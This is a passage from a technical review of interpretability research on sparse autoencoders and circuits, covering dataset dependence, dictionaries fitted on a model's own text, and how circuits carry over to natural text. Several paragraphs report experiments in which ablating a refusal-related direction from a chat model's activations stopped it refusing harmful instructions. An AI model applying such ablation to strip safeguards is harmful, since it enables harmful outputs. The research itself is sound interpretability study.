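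Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest that something like the rotation explains many of the differences between seeds. They fitted 96 dictionaries to GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the others. Most latents reappeared in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The unstable ones were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words, capitalization or punctuation. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or next-word prediction. However, these latents spanned similar spaces from one seed to another. The dictionaries apparently covered the same region of activation space but divided it up differently.

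A researcher could therefore compare these spaces as well as individual latents. If dictionaries fitted on sampled and real text have different latents but similar spaces, the sampled text may not have omitted anything. But a match between the spaces wouldn't show that any particular latent represents a feature the model uses.

The amount of text matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries fitted on random subsets of activations with a reference fitted on 500 million. Using the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose, they got these results for Gemma-2-2B:

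| Activations used | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each token. Reconstruction was close to the reference with 25 million activations, but the latents needed far more to match well. A small sample of text can therefore seem sufficient if the researcher checks only reconstruction.

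Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries fitted on a random fraction of the data and on all of it will have the same latents given enough data, but only if the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. The rotation in the linear model breaks this condition, and more text would not fix that. Their percentages may be higher than independent runs would give. In two of their three published example pairs, the matched latents have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries started from the same random values.

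They also tested whether the choice of fitting activations matters. Choosing activations that were as far apart as possible, instead of a random subset, raised the average length of the activation vectors by 19% to 29%. The resulting dictionaries reconstructed ordinary activations less well, but the automatically generated descriptions of their latents scored better in 79% of comparisons. Latents that are easy to describe therefore do not prove that the fitting text was representative.

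### A missing feature for refusal

The clearest example of dependence on text comes from Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They fitted two dictionaries to the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used the Pile, a large public collection of text of the kind used for pretraining, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 latents and used 400 million tokens, and they formatted the Pile text as if it were a user's message. They then tested both dictionaries on both kinds of text:

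| Fitted on | Tested on | Variance explained | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81.2% | 57 |
| The Pile | Chats | 75.4% | 75 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 80.8% | 63 |
| Chats | The Pile | 74.2% | 71 |

The mismatched dictionary used more latents but explained about 6 percentage points less of the variance on chats and 7 points less on the Pile. Each gap is between two dictionaries tested on the same model and text, so it corresponds in practice to the mismatch penalty.

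The effect on individual features was much larger. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues calculated it as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to reconstruct it from each dictionary's latents. One latent from the chat dictionary reconstructed it better than 32 from the Pile dictionary.

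That chat latent was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The closest latent in the Pile dictionary was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and seemed to represent references to harm in general. The researchers removed each latent's direction from the model's activations and tested the model on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction was better at stopping refusals than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

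Kissane and colleagues suggest that the dictionary fitted on the Pile lacks a latent for harmful instructions because the Pile contains few of them, though it has plenty of text about harm. Such a latent would do little to reduce the average error. If they are right, a larger dictionary might have found one, but they didn't test this.

They fitted only one dictionary of each kind to the chat model, so a Pile dictionary fitted with a different seed might have had a better refusal latent. The seed is a less likely explanation for the gap in reconstruction. Two dictionaries fitted separately on chats, one to the chat model and one to the base model (Qwen before chat training), both rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile dictionary did.

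The experiment shows that even a dictionary fitted on human writing can miss a mechanism when that writing differs from the text people give the model. It doesn't compare real text with synthesized text, because neither dataset consisted of text sampled from Qwen. The replies in LmSys were written by various chatbots, but the improvement didn't require them, since a dictionary fitted only on the users' instructions still beat the Pile dictionary on many of the tests, despite being fitted on a quarter as many tokens.

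A latent found on one kind of text may also fail to identify the same property in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 and found that latents indicating whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

### Separating a change of text from a change of model

A dictionary fitted on a base model faces two changes when a researcher uses it to study chats with the chat version. The text is different, and so are the model's weights. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the two changes one after the other. They fitted dictionaries to three layers of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text, and tested them in three settings:

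1. On the base model processing pretraining text.
2. On the base model processing chats. Unexplained variance rose by about 5%.
3. On the chat model processing chats. It rose by another 2% to 3%.

The change of text therefore mattered more than the change of model, as it did for refusal in Qwen1.5. In the newer Qwen2.5 models, however, neither change caused much loss. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

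The 5% is an imperfect measure of how much the mismatch hurts reconstruction, because it compares one dictionary on two kinds of text, and chats could be easier or harder for any dictionary to reconstruct. A better comparison is with dictionaries fitted directly on the chat models and on chats, which did about 9% better than the transferred ones with only a quarter as much text. The 9% reflects differences in both the text and the model, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

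Even when reconstruction transfers well, different latents may be active. Galichin and colleagues ran pairs of base and chat models on the same text and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the models' activations differed most. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift and argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

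They tested this on refusal in Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary fitted on the base model and pretraining text. They rebuilt the refusal direction from the latents that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model. Its cosine similarity to the true direction was 0.10 with two latents, 0.30 with eight and 0.51 with 64. Removing the 64-latent version from the chat model's activations stopped refusals about as effectively as removing the true direction. The dictionary fitted on pretraining text therefore still captured part of the refusal mechanism, but spread it over many latents. This agrees with the results for Qwen1.5, where 32 Pile latents couldn't match one chat latent.

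### Training a model on its own text

Gupte and colleagues developed the linear model to explain an experiment on self-consuming training, in which a model repeatedly trains on text it generated. They ran five rounds each on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each round, the latest version of the model generated about 5 million tokens at temperature 1, without truncated sampling, and then trained on them. A control version of each model trained for the same number of steps on new portions of the Pile.

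The control is necessary because any further training changes a model. The researchers tracked each model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p(token), so it is lower when the model predicts better. In the control, Pythia's perplexity rose from 23 to about 30, possibly because of the training settings, while Gemma's fell. After five rounds, perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for the self-trained Pythia and 1.46 times for the self-trained Gemma.

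The original dictionaries also became less accurate on the self-trained models than on the controls. In Gemma, the effect was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Refitting the dictionaries to each new version of the models removed most of the difference in reconstruction.

In the linear model, refitting the dictionary reduces the error gap between the self-trained model and the control by exactly the difference between their mismatch penalties. Suppose the original dictionary has an error of 2.0 on the self-trained model and 1.4 on the control, and refitting lowers these errors to 1.1 and 1.0. The mismatch penalties are then 0.9 and 0.4, which differ by 0.5, and the gap shrinks by the same amount, from 0.6 to 0.1. The remaining 0.1 would mean that the self-trained model's activations are slightly harder to reconstruct even with a suitable dictionary.

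Refitting did less for individual latents. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the latents for 35 tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or a person's profession. In Pythia, classifiers that used only one, two or five latents remained worse on the self-trained model than on the control after refitting. Classifiers that used every latent did about as well on both models, so the information was still present but less concentrated in single latents.

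A rotation would produce this result, though Gupte and colleagues don't claim to have shown that one occurred. Gemma, however, showed no consistent loss of this kind after refitting, and tests that removed selected latents gave mixed results in both models. The researchers ran each sequence of training rounds only once, so their error bars cover variation in refitting the dictionaries but not in training the models. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the result for single latents in Pythia is due to the self-generated text.

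The experiment changed the model as well as the text. The self-trained Pythia had different weights from the original, and the researchers measured reconstruction on real web text, not on the model's samples. The results therefore don't show what happens when a researcher fits a dictionary on samples from an unchanged model. A direct test would hold the model fixed and fit several dictionaries on each kind of text, using different seeds. Cho and colleagues' work on FaithfulSAE is closer to this design.

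## Sparse dictionaries fitted on a model's own text

Cho and colleagues presented FaithfulSAE in July 2025, at the student workshop of a computational linguistics conference. FaithfulSAEs are sparse autoencoders fitted only on text that the studied model generated. If they are as good as those fitted on human writing, a researcher can list a model's features without any of its training data.

### The argument for sampled text

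The case for FaithfulSAE rests on three premises:

1. Text from outside the model, such as web pages, includes passages that the model never learned to handle.
2. A dictionary fitted on such passages picks up spurious features that misrepresent the model, and it varies more from one random seed to another.
3. Text that the model samples stays within what the model has learned.

It would follow that a dictionary fitted on sampled text has fewer spurious features and is more stable.

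The second premise depends on what counts as spurious. Suppose a feature activates only on legal Latin, which the model handles badly. The feature is still part of how the model responds to legal Latin. It is an artifact only relative to data without legal Latin, and people do give models text that the models handle badly.

The third premise is true almost by construction, apart from the nonsense strings that sampling adds. But a sample can stay within what a model has learned without covering all of it. Even if all three premises are right, they show only that sampled text leads to few artifacts, and a dictionary fitted on that text could still omit some of what the model has learned.

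### The dictionaries and the text

Cho and colleagues made two comparisons. The first was with instruction data, using three collections of requests and model answers (FLAN, Open-Instruct and Alpaca). It used two Pythia models, which had no instruction training, so this kind of text should be unfamiliar to them. The second comparison was with the Pile and FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and used GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and three Llama models.

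The researchers fitted TopK dictionaries with 12,288 to 18,432 latents, usually to a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. They used 100 million tokens for each dictionary, or 150 million for the largest Llama, and fitted every dictionary twice with different random seeds.

### Agreement between seeds

To measure stability, Cho and colleagues counted shared latents much as Paulo and Belrose did, but matched only the decoder directions, which is a more lenient test. The results for the Pythia models were:

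| Fitted on | Shared latents, Pythia 1.4B | Shared latents, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Text from the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text did clearly better than instruction data for the larger model, but for the smaller one it beat Alpaca by only about ten latents out of 14,336.

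The second row is a stricter test, because both Pythia models learned from the Pile and should write similar text. Even so, the larger model's dictionaries were about as unstable on the smaller model's text as on Alpaca. Cho and colleagues take this as further evidence that a model's own text suits it best. But each percentage comes from a single pair of seeds, so we don't know how much it would vary across seeds.

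Besides unfamiliar text, repetition could also explain FLAN's low scores, because FLAN builds many of its examples from templates. On repetitive text, many latents might rarely activate and so stay close to their random starting values. These latents would differ between seeds even if the model handled the text perfectly.

Against web text, the advantage disappeared:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
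|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

For every model except GPT-2, dictionaries fitted on the model's own text were less stable than those fitted on either web collection. For GPT-2, they were less stable only than those fitted on the better web collection. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of web collections and to Gemma and Llama having already learned from web text. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the first premise does not hold for the kind of text researchers use most often.

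The decline from Llama 1B to Llama 8B is probably weak evidence about the models themselves. The learning rate fell from 0.0002 to 0.00006 over the same range, so the larger models' latents may have moved less from their random starting values. Cho and colleagues gave Llama 8B extra tokens to make sure fitting converged, but Ghosh and colleagues found that latents can keep changing long after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving.

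### Probes and reconstruction

Cho and colleagues next measured how much useful information survives reconstruction. They passed a model's activations through a dictionary, averaged the reconstructions over each text, and trained a simple classifier on the result. The three tasks were to classify film reviews (SST-2) and business reviews (Yelp) as positive or negative, and to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Dictionaries fitted on the model's own text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task.

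The margins were small. Averaged over all 18 combinations, accuracy was 81.0% for the model's own text, 80.9% for FineWeb and 80.8% for the Pile. One of the 12 wins was by 68.89% to 68.88%. Six of the wins were on CoLA, where these dictionaries averaged 72.0%. Always answering "grammatical" would score about 70% there, because about 70% of the sentences are grammatical. On SST-2, FineWeb had a higher average than the model's own text, 82.7% to 81.4%.

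These classifiers also can't show whether individual latents are meaningful, because they use the reconstructed activations, and rotating the latents as described earlier for the linear model doesn't change those activations.

Cho and colleagues then tested reconstruction on the three collections they had used to fit dictionaries, plus OpenWebText and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They replaced a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They report that the FineWeb dictionaries did significantly worse than those fitted on the model's own text and varied more across all five collections. The Pile dictionaries did about as well as those fitted on the model's own text.

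This tie with the Pile is the paper's most encouraging result for a researcher without training data, because it suggests that a dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations on human writing without being fitted on any. The FineWeb result also shows that stability is a poor predictor of reconstruction, since the FineWeb dictionaries were the more stable ones for four of the five models. But Gupte and colleagues showed with their linear model that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss features.

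### "Fake" features

The last measure is the one closest to the second premise. Cho and colleagues gave the models a million tokens of random sequences and called a latent "fake" if it was active on more than 10% of them. They report the share of fake latents, which was lowest for the model's own text in five of seven models. Multiplying the shares by the size of the dictionaries gives the average number of fake latents in each:

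| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Fake, own text | Fake, the Pile | Fake, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 1B | 14,336 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3B | 18,432 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 8B | 16,384 | 68.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 18,432 | 100.0 | 104.5 | 110.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14,336 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 15,360 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 |

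The problem affects less than 1% of the latents in any dictionary, whichever text the researchers used. The differences are largest for the two bigger Llama models, at 15 to 22 latents.

It is also doubtful that these latents are fake in the argument's sense. A latent that is active on random tokens may be active on nearly everything, including real text, and may do something useful there, such as tracking position in the text. To call it an artifact, a researcher would have to show that it is inactive on real text or that removing it there changes nothing.

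The measure would also miss the spurious features that the second premise predicts. In a dictionary of 14,336 latents with 48 active at a time, the average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens. Suppose one latent responds to a quirk of web pages, such as the wording of cookie notices. Random tokens almost never form a cookie notice, so the latent would stay far below the 10% threshold and count as genuine.

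The Pythia models are the exception to the pattern, and they are also the only models in the table known to have been trained on one of the two web collections, the Pile. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text does well here because it overlaps with Pythia's training data. If so, sampled text is a reasonable substitute for training data that a researcher can't get, but has no advantage over the training data itself. The explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because dictionaries fitted on FineWeb had slightly fewer fake latents than those fitted on the Pile for both models. The gaps are only one to five latents, however, so none of this may mean much.

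### What the samples left out

Cho and colleagues also checked what share of each model's vocabulary never appeared in its samples. It was about 4% for the two smaller Llama models and 2% for Llama 8B, which had a larger sample. Both figures fall between those given earlier for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B.

Coverage was much lower for the first token of each text, ranging from 0.4% of the vocabulary for Gemma 2B to 21.5% for GPT-2 Small. Every Gemma text began with one of about 1,000 tokens, out of 256,000. The rest of a text depends on how it begins. A text that begins with an import statement is probably code, so if few samples begin that way, code and the features that process it may be scarce.

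A low percentage isn't necessarily a fault, since most tokens are fragments that no sensible text would begin with. It is fairer to compare the sample's first tokens with the probabilities that the model itself assigns them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was only 0.11 for Llama 8B but 2.24 for Gemma. A divergence of 2.24 means that a typical first token was about nine times as likely under Gemma's own probabilities as its frequency in the sample implies (e^2.24 ≈ 9.4), so the sample did not closely match even Gemma's own distribution.

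Cho and colleagues think the narrow range of openings may explain why web text gave more stable dictionaries. They suggest sampling the first token uniformly from the whole vocabulary, or raising the temperature. Either change would add variety by making the model continue text it would rarely have written, which is suspect under the first premise. A larger sample would avoid this problem, but it would take more compute to generate and might still miss the rarest features.

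### The comparison that is missing

Both stability tables compare dictionaries fitted on the same text. Cho and colleagues never match the latents from sampled text with those from the Pile, so their results don't show whether the two kinds of text lead to the same features.

The overlap between seeds is the baseline for such a comparison. For Llama 1B, comparing a Pile dictionary with an own-text dictionary would show that the choice of text matters only if they shared well under 55% of their latents. Cho and colleagues have published their dictionaries, so other researchers could calculate this overlap without fitting new ones.

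An unmatched latent from the sampled-text dictionary might be an artifact, or it might be a feature that the Pile dictionary missed because of its random seed. Running the model on the Pile would show whether the latent is ever active there. An unmatched latent from the Pile dictionary is an omission from the sampled-text dictionary if it represents a real feature that was active too rarely in the sampled text for that dictionary to learn it.

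There doesn't seem to be a published replication of FaithfulSAE. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no chat models and didn't examine whether individual latents make sense.

### Features that separate human from machine text

Without the direct comparison, the next best evidence comes from comparing which latents are active on human-written and machine-written text. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran Gemma-2-2B on a collection of texts by people and by many language models. They added up each latent's activations over a text and trained a classifier on the totals. At layer 16, this classifier detected machine-written text better than the best previous detector for the collection.

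Some single latents were good at detecting text from recent chatbots by themselves, especially on finance and medicine, but some of these did worse than chance on older models. Detection was hardest for essays and reviews, and it got harder when the prompt asked for a less formal style. Kuznetsov and colleagues interpreted the latents by reading the texts that activated them and by increasing their activations while the model wrote. One latent corresponded to repetition, another to long-winded introductions and another to formality.

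If sampled text has too many long-winded introductions, a dictionary fitted on it may devote several latents to them and leave fewer for rarer features. But most of the text came from models other than Gemma-2-2B, and much of it was written in response to a prompt. A base model given only the start-of-text marker may write differently, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for FaithfulSAE.

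A latent can also separate the two kinds of text by picking up a superficial cue. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent, active mostly on periods, that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In that dataset, the machine-written texts tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space, so the latent had picked up a difference in how the files were prepared. Kuznetsov and colleagues checked for such cues and found little overlap between the latents most sensitive to them and the ones their classifier relied on.

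### When a model reads its own writing

A model may also process text differently because it wrote the text itself. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. They measured the entropy of each model's predictions, which is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

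Chat training seems to cause this difference. OLMo-3 32B has released versions from several stages of training, and its base version showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text. The difference appeared after the first stage of chat training, at first only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also sorted Llama-3.1-70B's activations by quantities such as entropy and surprise (how unlikely the model had found the token it just read), and compared the directions along which the activations changed in the base and chat versions. When the chat version read web text, seven of its eight directions were fairly similar to the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. When it wrote its own replies, all eight similarities were between −0.06 and −0.38.

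That comparison changed the format as well as the writer. The researchers therefore kept the chat format and replaced Llama's replies with those of a Qwen model. The directions for the two sets of replies were still nearly perpendicular, so Llama appears to represent the same quantity in different directions depending on whether it wrote the replies. However, the Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters, and its replies may also have differed from Llama's in quality. Replies from a model closer to Llama in ability would be a better control.

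If the finding holds up, a dictionary fitted only on a chat model's own replies could contain an entropy latent that is inactive on text written by anyone else, and lack the entropy latent that is active on that text. The consequences may be minor, because when the researchers pushed the activations along the own-reply entropy direction, the output's entropy changed by 0.04 nats, whereas a direction that controlled it would have changed it by about 0.9. The directions for surprise did change the output's entropy, so a dictionary that represented surprise wrongly could mislead a researcher about the model's behavior.

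None of this counts against FaithfulSAE as tested, because Cho and colleagues used only base models. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) also found that the base version of Llama 3 8B could barely tell its own text from human text, if at all. The chat version could, and the study found a direction in its activations that controlled its answer about whether it had written a text.

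Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, asked ten models to pick out their own answers and found no consistent self-recognition. The models seemed to choose whichever answer they judged best. But a model can process its own text differently from other text without being able to identify it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that when Llama explicitly reports whether someone else wrote the start of its answer, it uses a different mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy.

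### Dictionaries for chat models

A chat model's replies to genuine user prompts, unlike a base model's samples from an empty prompt, are real data in the sense that they are part of the model's input in ordinary use. Each token the model generates is added to the input for the next one, so much of the text it processes is its own.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) was the first large public set of dictionaries, with more than 400 fitted to Google's Gemma 2 models, mostly to the base versions. For the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model, Lieberum and colleagues used the same kind of documents as for the base models but put each one in the place of a user's message, so the data contained no replies from the model.

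Lieberum and colleagues tested the dictionaries on 1,024 replies the chat model had generated at temperature 1. Replacing the activations with reconstructions from the base model's dictionaries harmed next-token prediction only slightly more than using the chat model's dictionaries. The base dictionaries left somewhat more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

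Both sets of dictionaries were fitted on documents, so this result is about a change of model, and we can't tell from it whether fitting on replies would have found features that both sets lacked. The entropy direction in Llama is the kind of feature they might have missed. It is specific to the model's own replies and hardly affects the output, so leaving it out would raise the unexplained variance more than the prediction loss. Gemma 2 9B may be too small for the effect to be strong, though.

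The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), does use the model's own replies. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind (2025) released the dictionaries in December 2025. For the chat versions, the researchers took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma model write the replies. They then continued fitting the base model's dictionary on these conversations, which is faster than starting again and makes it easier to compare the base and chat versions latent by latent.

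This procedure avoids the narrow openings of FaithfulSAE's samples, because real users write the first part of every text. The dictionaries also keep, at least at first, what they learned from pretraining documents. Their coverage still depends on the prompts, because the model won't write about a topic that no user in the two collections asks about.

LMSYS-Chat-1M would also allow a clean test of whether authorship matters, because it contains other chatbots' replies to the same prompts. A researcher could fit one dictionary on those replies and another on Gemma's, using several seeds for each, and then check which latents appear only when Gemma is the author.

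## Circuits found on artificial prompts and tested on natural text

A sparse dictionary lists features, but researchers need a circuit to show how a model combines them to produce a particular behavior. The most direct test of whether circuits carry over from synthesized to real text would be to find one on text sampled from a model and then check it on a real corpus. It isn't clear that anyone has published such a test. Researchers usually find circuits on prompts they build from templates or random tokens, and some have then tested these circuits on natural text or on reworded prompts. Their results are only indirect evidence about circuits found on a model's own text.

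### How researchers find and score a circuit

Circuit methods treat a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects one node to a later node that reads its output. The search uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet" (the clean prompt), which calls for a plural verb, and "The key to the cabinet" (the corrupted prompt), which calls for a singular one. A widely used method called ACDC works roughly like this:

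1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt again, but make one edge carry the value it had on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's preference for a plural verb hardly changes, leave that edge at its corrupted value from then on. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat this for the other edges. The edges that still respond to the clean prompt at the end form the circuit.

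Activation patching can be applied to one connection at a time, but this is slow for large models. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, average the estimates over many prompt pairs, and keep the connections with the largest effects.

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness, which Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define as follows. Let M(x) be the probability of the correct verb forms after prompt x minus the probability of the wrong ones, where "correct" means correct for the clean prompt. Then

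faithfulness = [M_circuit(clean) − M_circuit(corrupted)] / [M_model(clean) − M_model(corrupted)]

To compute M_circuit, researchers let only the circuit's edges respond to the prompt and hold all other edges at their corrupted values. Suppose M_model is 0.6 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, a difference of 1.1. If M_circuit is 0.38 on the clean prompt, it is 0.88 above the corrupted value, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.88/1.1 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole difference.

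Faithfulness is the circuit's difference divided by the full model's, so it can be misleading when the full model barely distinguishes the prompts. If the model's difference is 0.60 and the circuit's is 0.50, faithfulness is 0.83. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, faithfulness is 11, although the circuit is off by 0.10 in both cases. For one prompt, Wu and colleagues found a 31-edge circuit whose faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal, but after they added more edges, it was off by about 80. They attribute most such extreme scores to small denominators rather than missing edges.

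A circuit depends on its prompts because the search finds only components that behave differently on the two prompts in a pair. For example, the model also has to predict that a verb could come next, but the components that do this probably have similar activations on both prompts. Patching them changes little, so the search leaves them out. The faithfulness test doesn't reveal the omission because it holds those components at values that are right for both prompts. Natural and sampled text rarely comes in matched pairs, which may be one reason researchers write their own prompts.

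### Induction heads on web text

Induction is a good first case because a model can continue "A B … A" with B even when the tokens are random. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) built 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. A head counted as an induction head if its attention from the final A to B was at least 50 times what uniform attention would give, or about 20% of its total attention.

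Xu then set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured how often B was still the model's top prediction. For comparison, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The three models each use about a billion parameters per token, although OLMoE has seven billion in total:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without the induction heads | Without the random heads |
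|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing the induction heads nearly eliminated correct predictions in every model, but there were few to begin with. OLMo went from 20 correct sequences to one. In OLMoE, removing random heads also did a lot of damage, so the effect of removing the induction heads was only about 1.4 times as large.

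Xu tested the heads on natural text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In OLMoE, removing the four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and lowered the correct token's raw score 13.5 times as much. Xu reports that the induction heads found on random tokens in Pythia 410M also matter for natural text, but gives no figure. Xu concludes that the circuit found on random tokens is the one that performs induction on real text.

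The ratios are hard to interpret because Xu doesn't report the drops behind them, and a drop of 7.5 percentage points against 1 gives the same ratio as 0.75 against 0.1. The main results also use only one random set of heads per condition. When Xu tried eight more random sets for OLMoE, matched to a broader selection of induction heads, accuracy on the artificial sequences ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%, compared with 4.80% for the intact model. If the random comparison varies as much on web text, another set could give a very different ratio.

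The web text test also covers more than induction, because it includes every position where the next token has already appeared in the text, even if a different token came before it. In "The cat sat on the mat because the", the final "the" would count, although the one before it followed "on" rather than "because". Removing the heads therefore harms the prediction of repeated tokens, but we can't tell how much of that harm comes from the "A B … A" pattern.

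Even a large, reliable effect would be evidence only that these heads matter on real text, not that they explain the behavior there. Redwood Research's test of the simple two-head account showed how much such a description can miss on web text.

Xu also followed a small GPT-2-style model that trained first on FineWeb and then on OpenWebText. The same five heads qualified as induction heads before and after the switch, though Xu made this comparison on random tokens too.

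### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement provides a more thorough test, because researchers have tried the same circuit on several sentence structures and on natural sentences. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used 400 pairs of prompts like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" to find a very small circuit in Pythia 1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the end of the prompt, and the other eight raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms.

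They measured the model's preference with the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the original prompt's correct verb and the wrong one. On new prompts from the template, G was 3.48, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. Two interventions then tested the circuit:

- For necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, which removes information about the particular subject. G fell to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 ≈ 78%.
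- For sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the other prompt in the pair. G fell to −2.29, which means the model now preferred the other verb form. Replacing the subject itself would give −3.48, so the sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 83%.

They repeated both tests on three other templates and on 80 examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

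| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| With a subject relative clause, as in "The key that opens the cabinet" | 86% | 89% |
| With an object relative clause, as in "The key that the guard dropped" | 76% | 80% |
| With nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with words that Yao and colleagues hadn't used to find it. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms. Most changes to the template, such as a longer phrase after the subject, left sufficiency between 81% and 88%.

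The exception was prompts with an adverb before the verb, such as "The key to the cabinet usually". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and after the swap the model still scored the original verb form slightly higher. The model itself handled these prompts well, with an agreement gap of 3.70, slightly larger than without the adverb, so it must have relied on something outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons that determine the verb form may be specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase, and that researchers could look for other neurons that do this after an adverb.

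This is the clearest omission in the circuit studies, and it makes the WikiText result harder to interpret. Many of the WikiText examples, such as "The cost of construction is", have the same structure as the original template. Their vocabulary is natural, but the researchers selected them and wrote the other sentence in each pair, such as "The influences of weather on chick survival are". The 82% is therefore good evidence for natural sentences of this type, but not an estimate for all Wikipedia sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject. A sample with more adverbs would probably give a lower figure.

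The circuit also covers only part of the model's agreement mechanism, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. They left out the first MLP layer, which may construct the number feature the circuit carries, and a weaker attention head that also carries some of the signal.

### A circuit for answering questions from a passage

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) applies a similar test to a more useful task, finding the answer to a question in a supplied passage. It uses a specially made probe dataset to find a circuit in each of three models, then removes the circuit's edges while the models answer questions from other datasets. These include HotPotQA and Natural Questions, which consists of questions that people typed into a search engine. Removing the circuit's edges reduced accuracy much more than removing a random circuit's edges.

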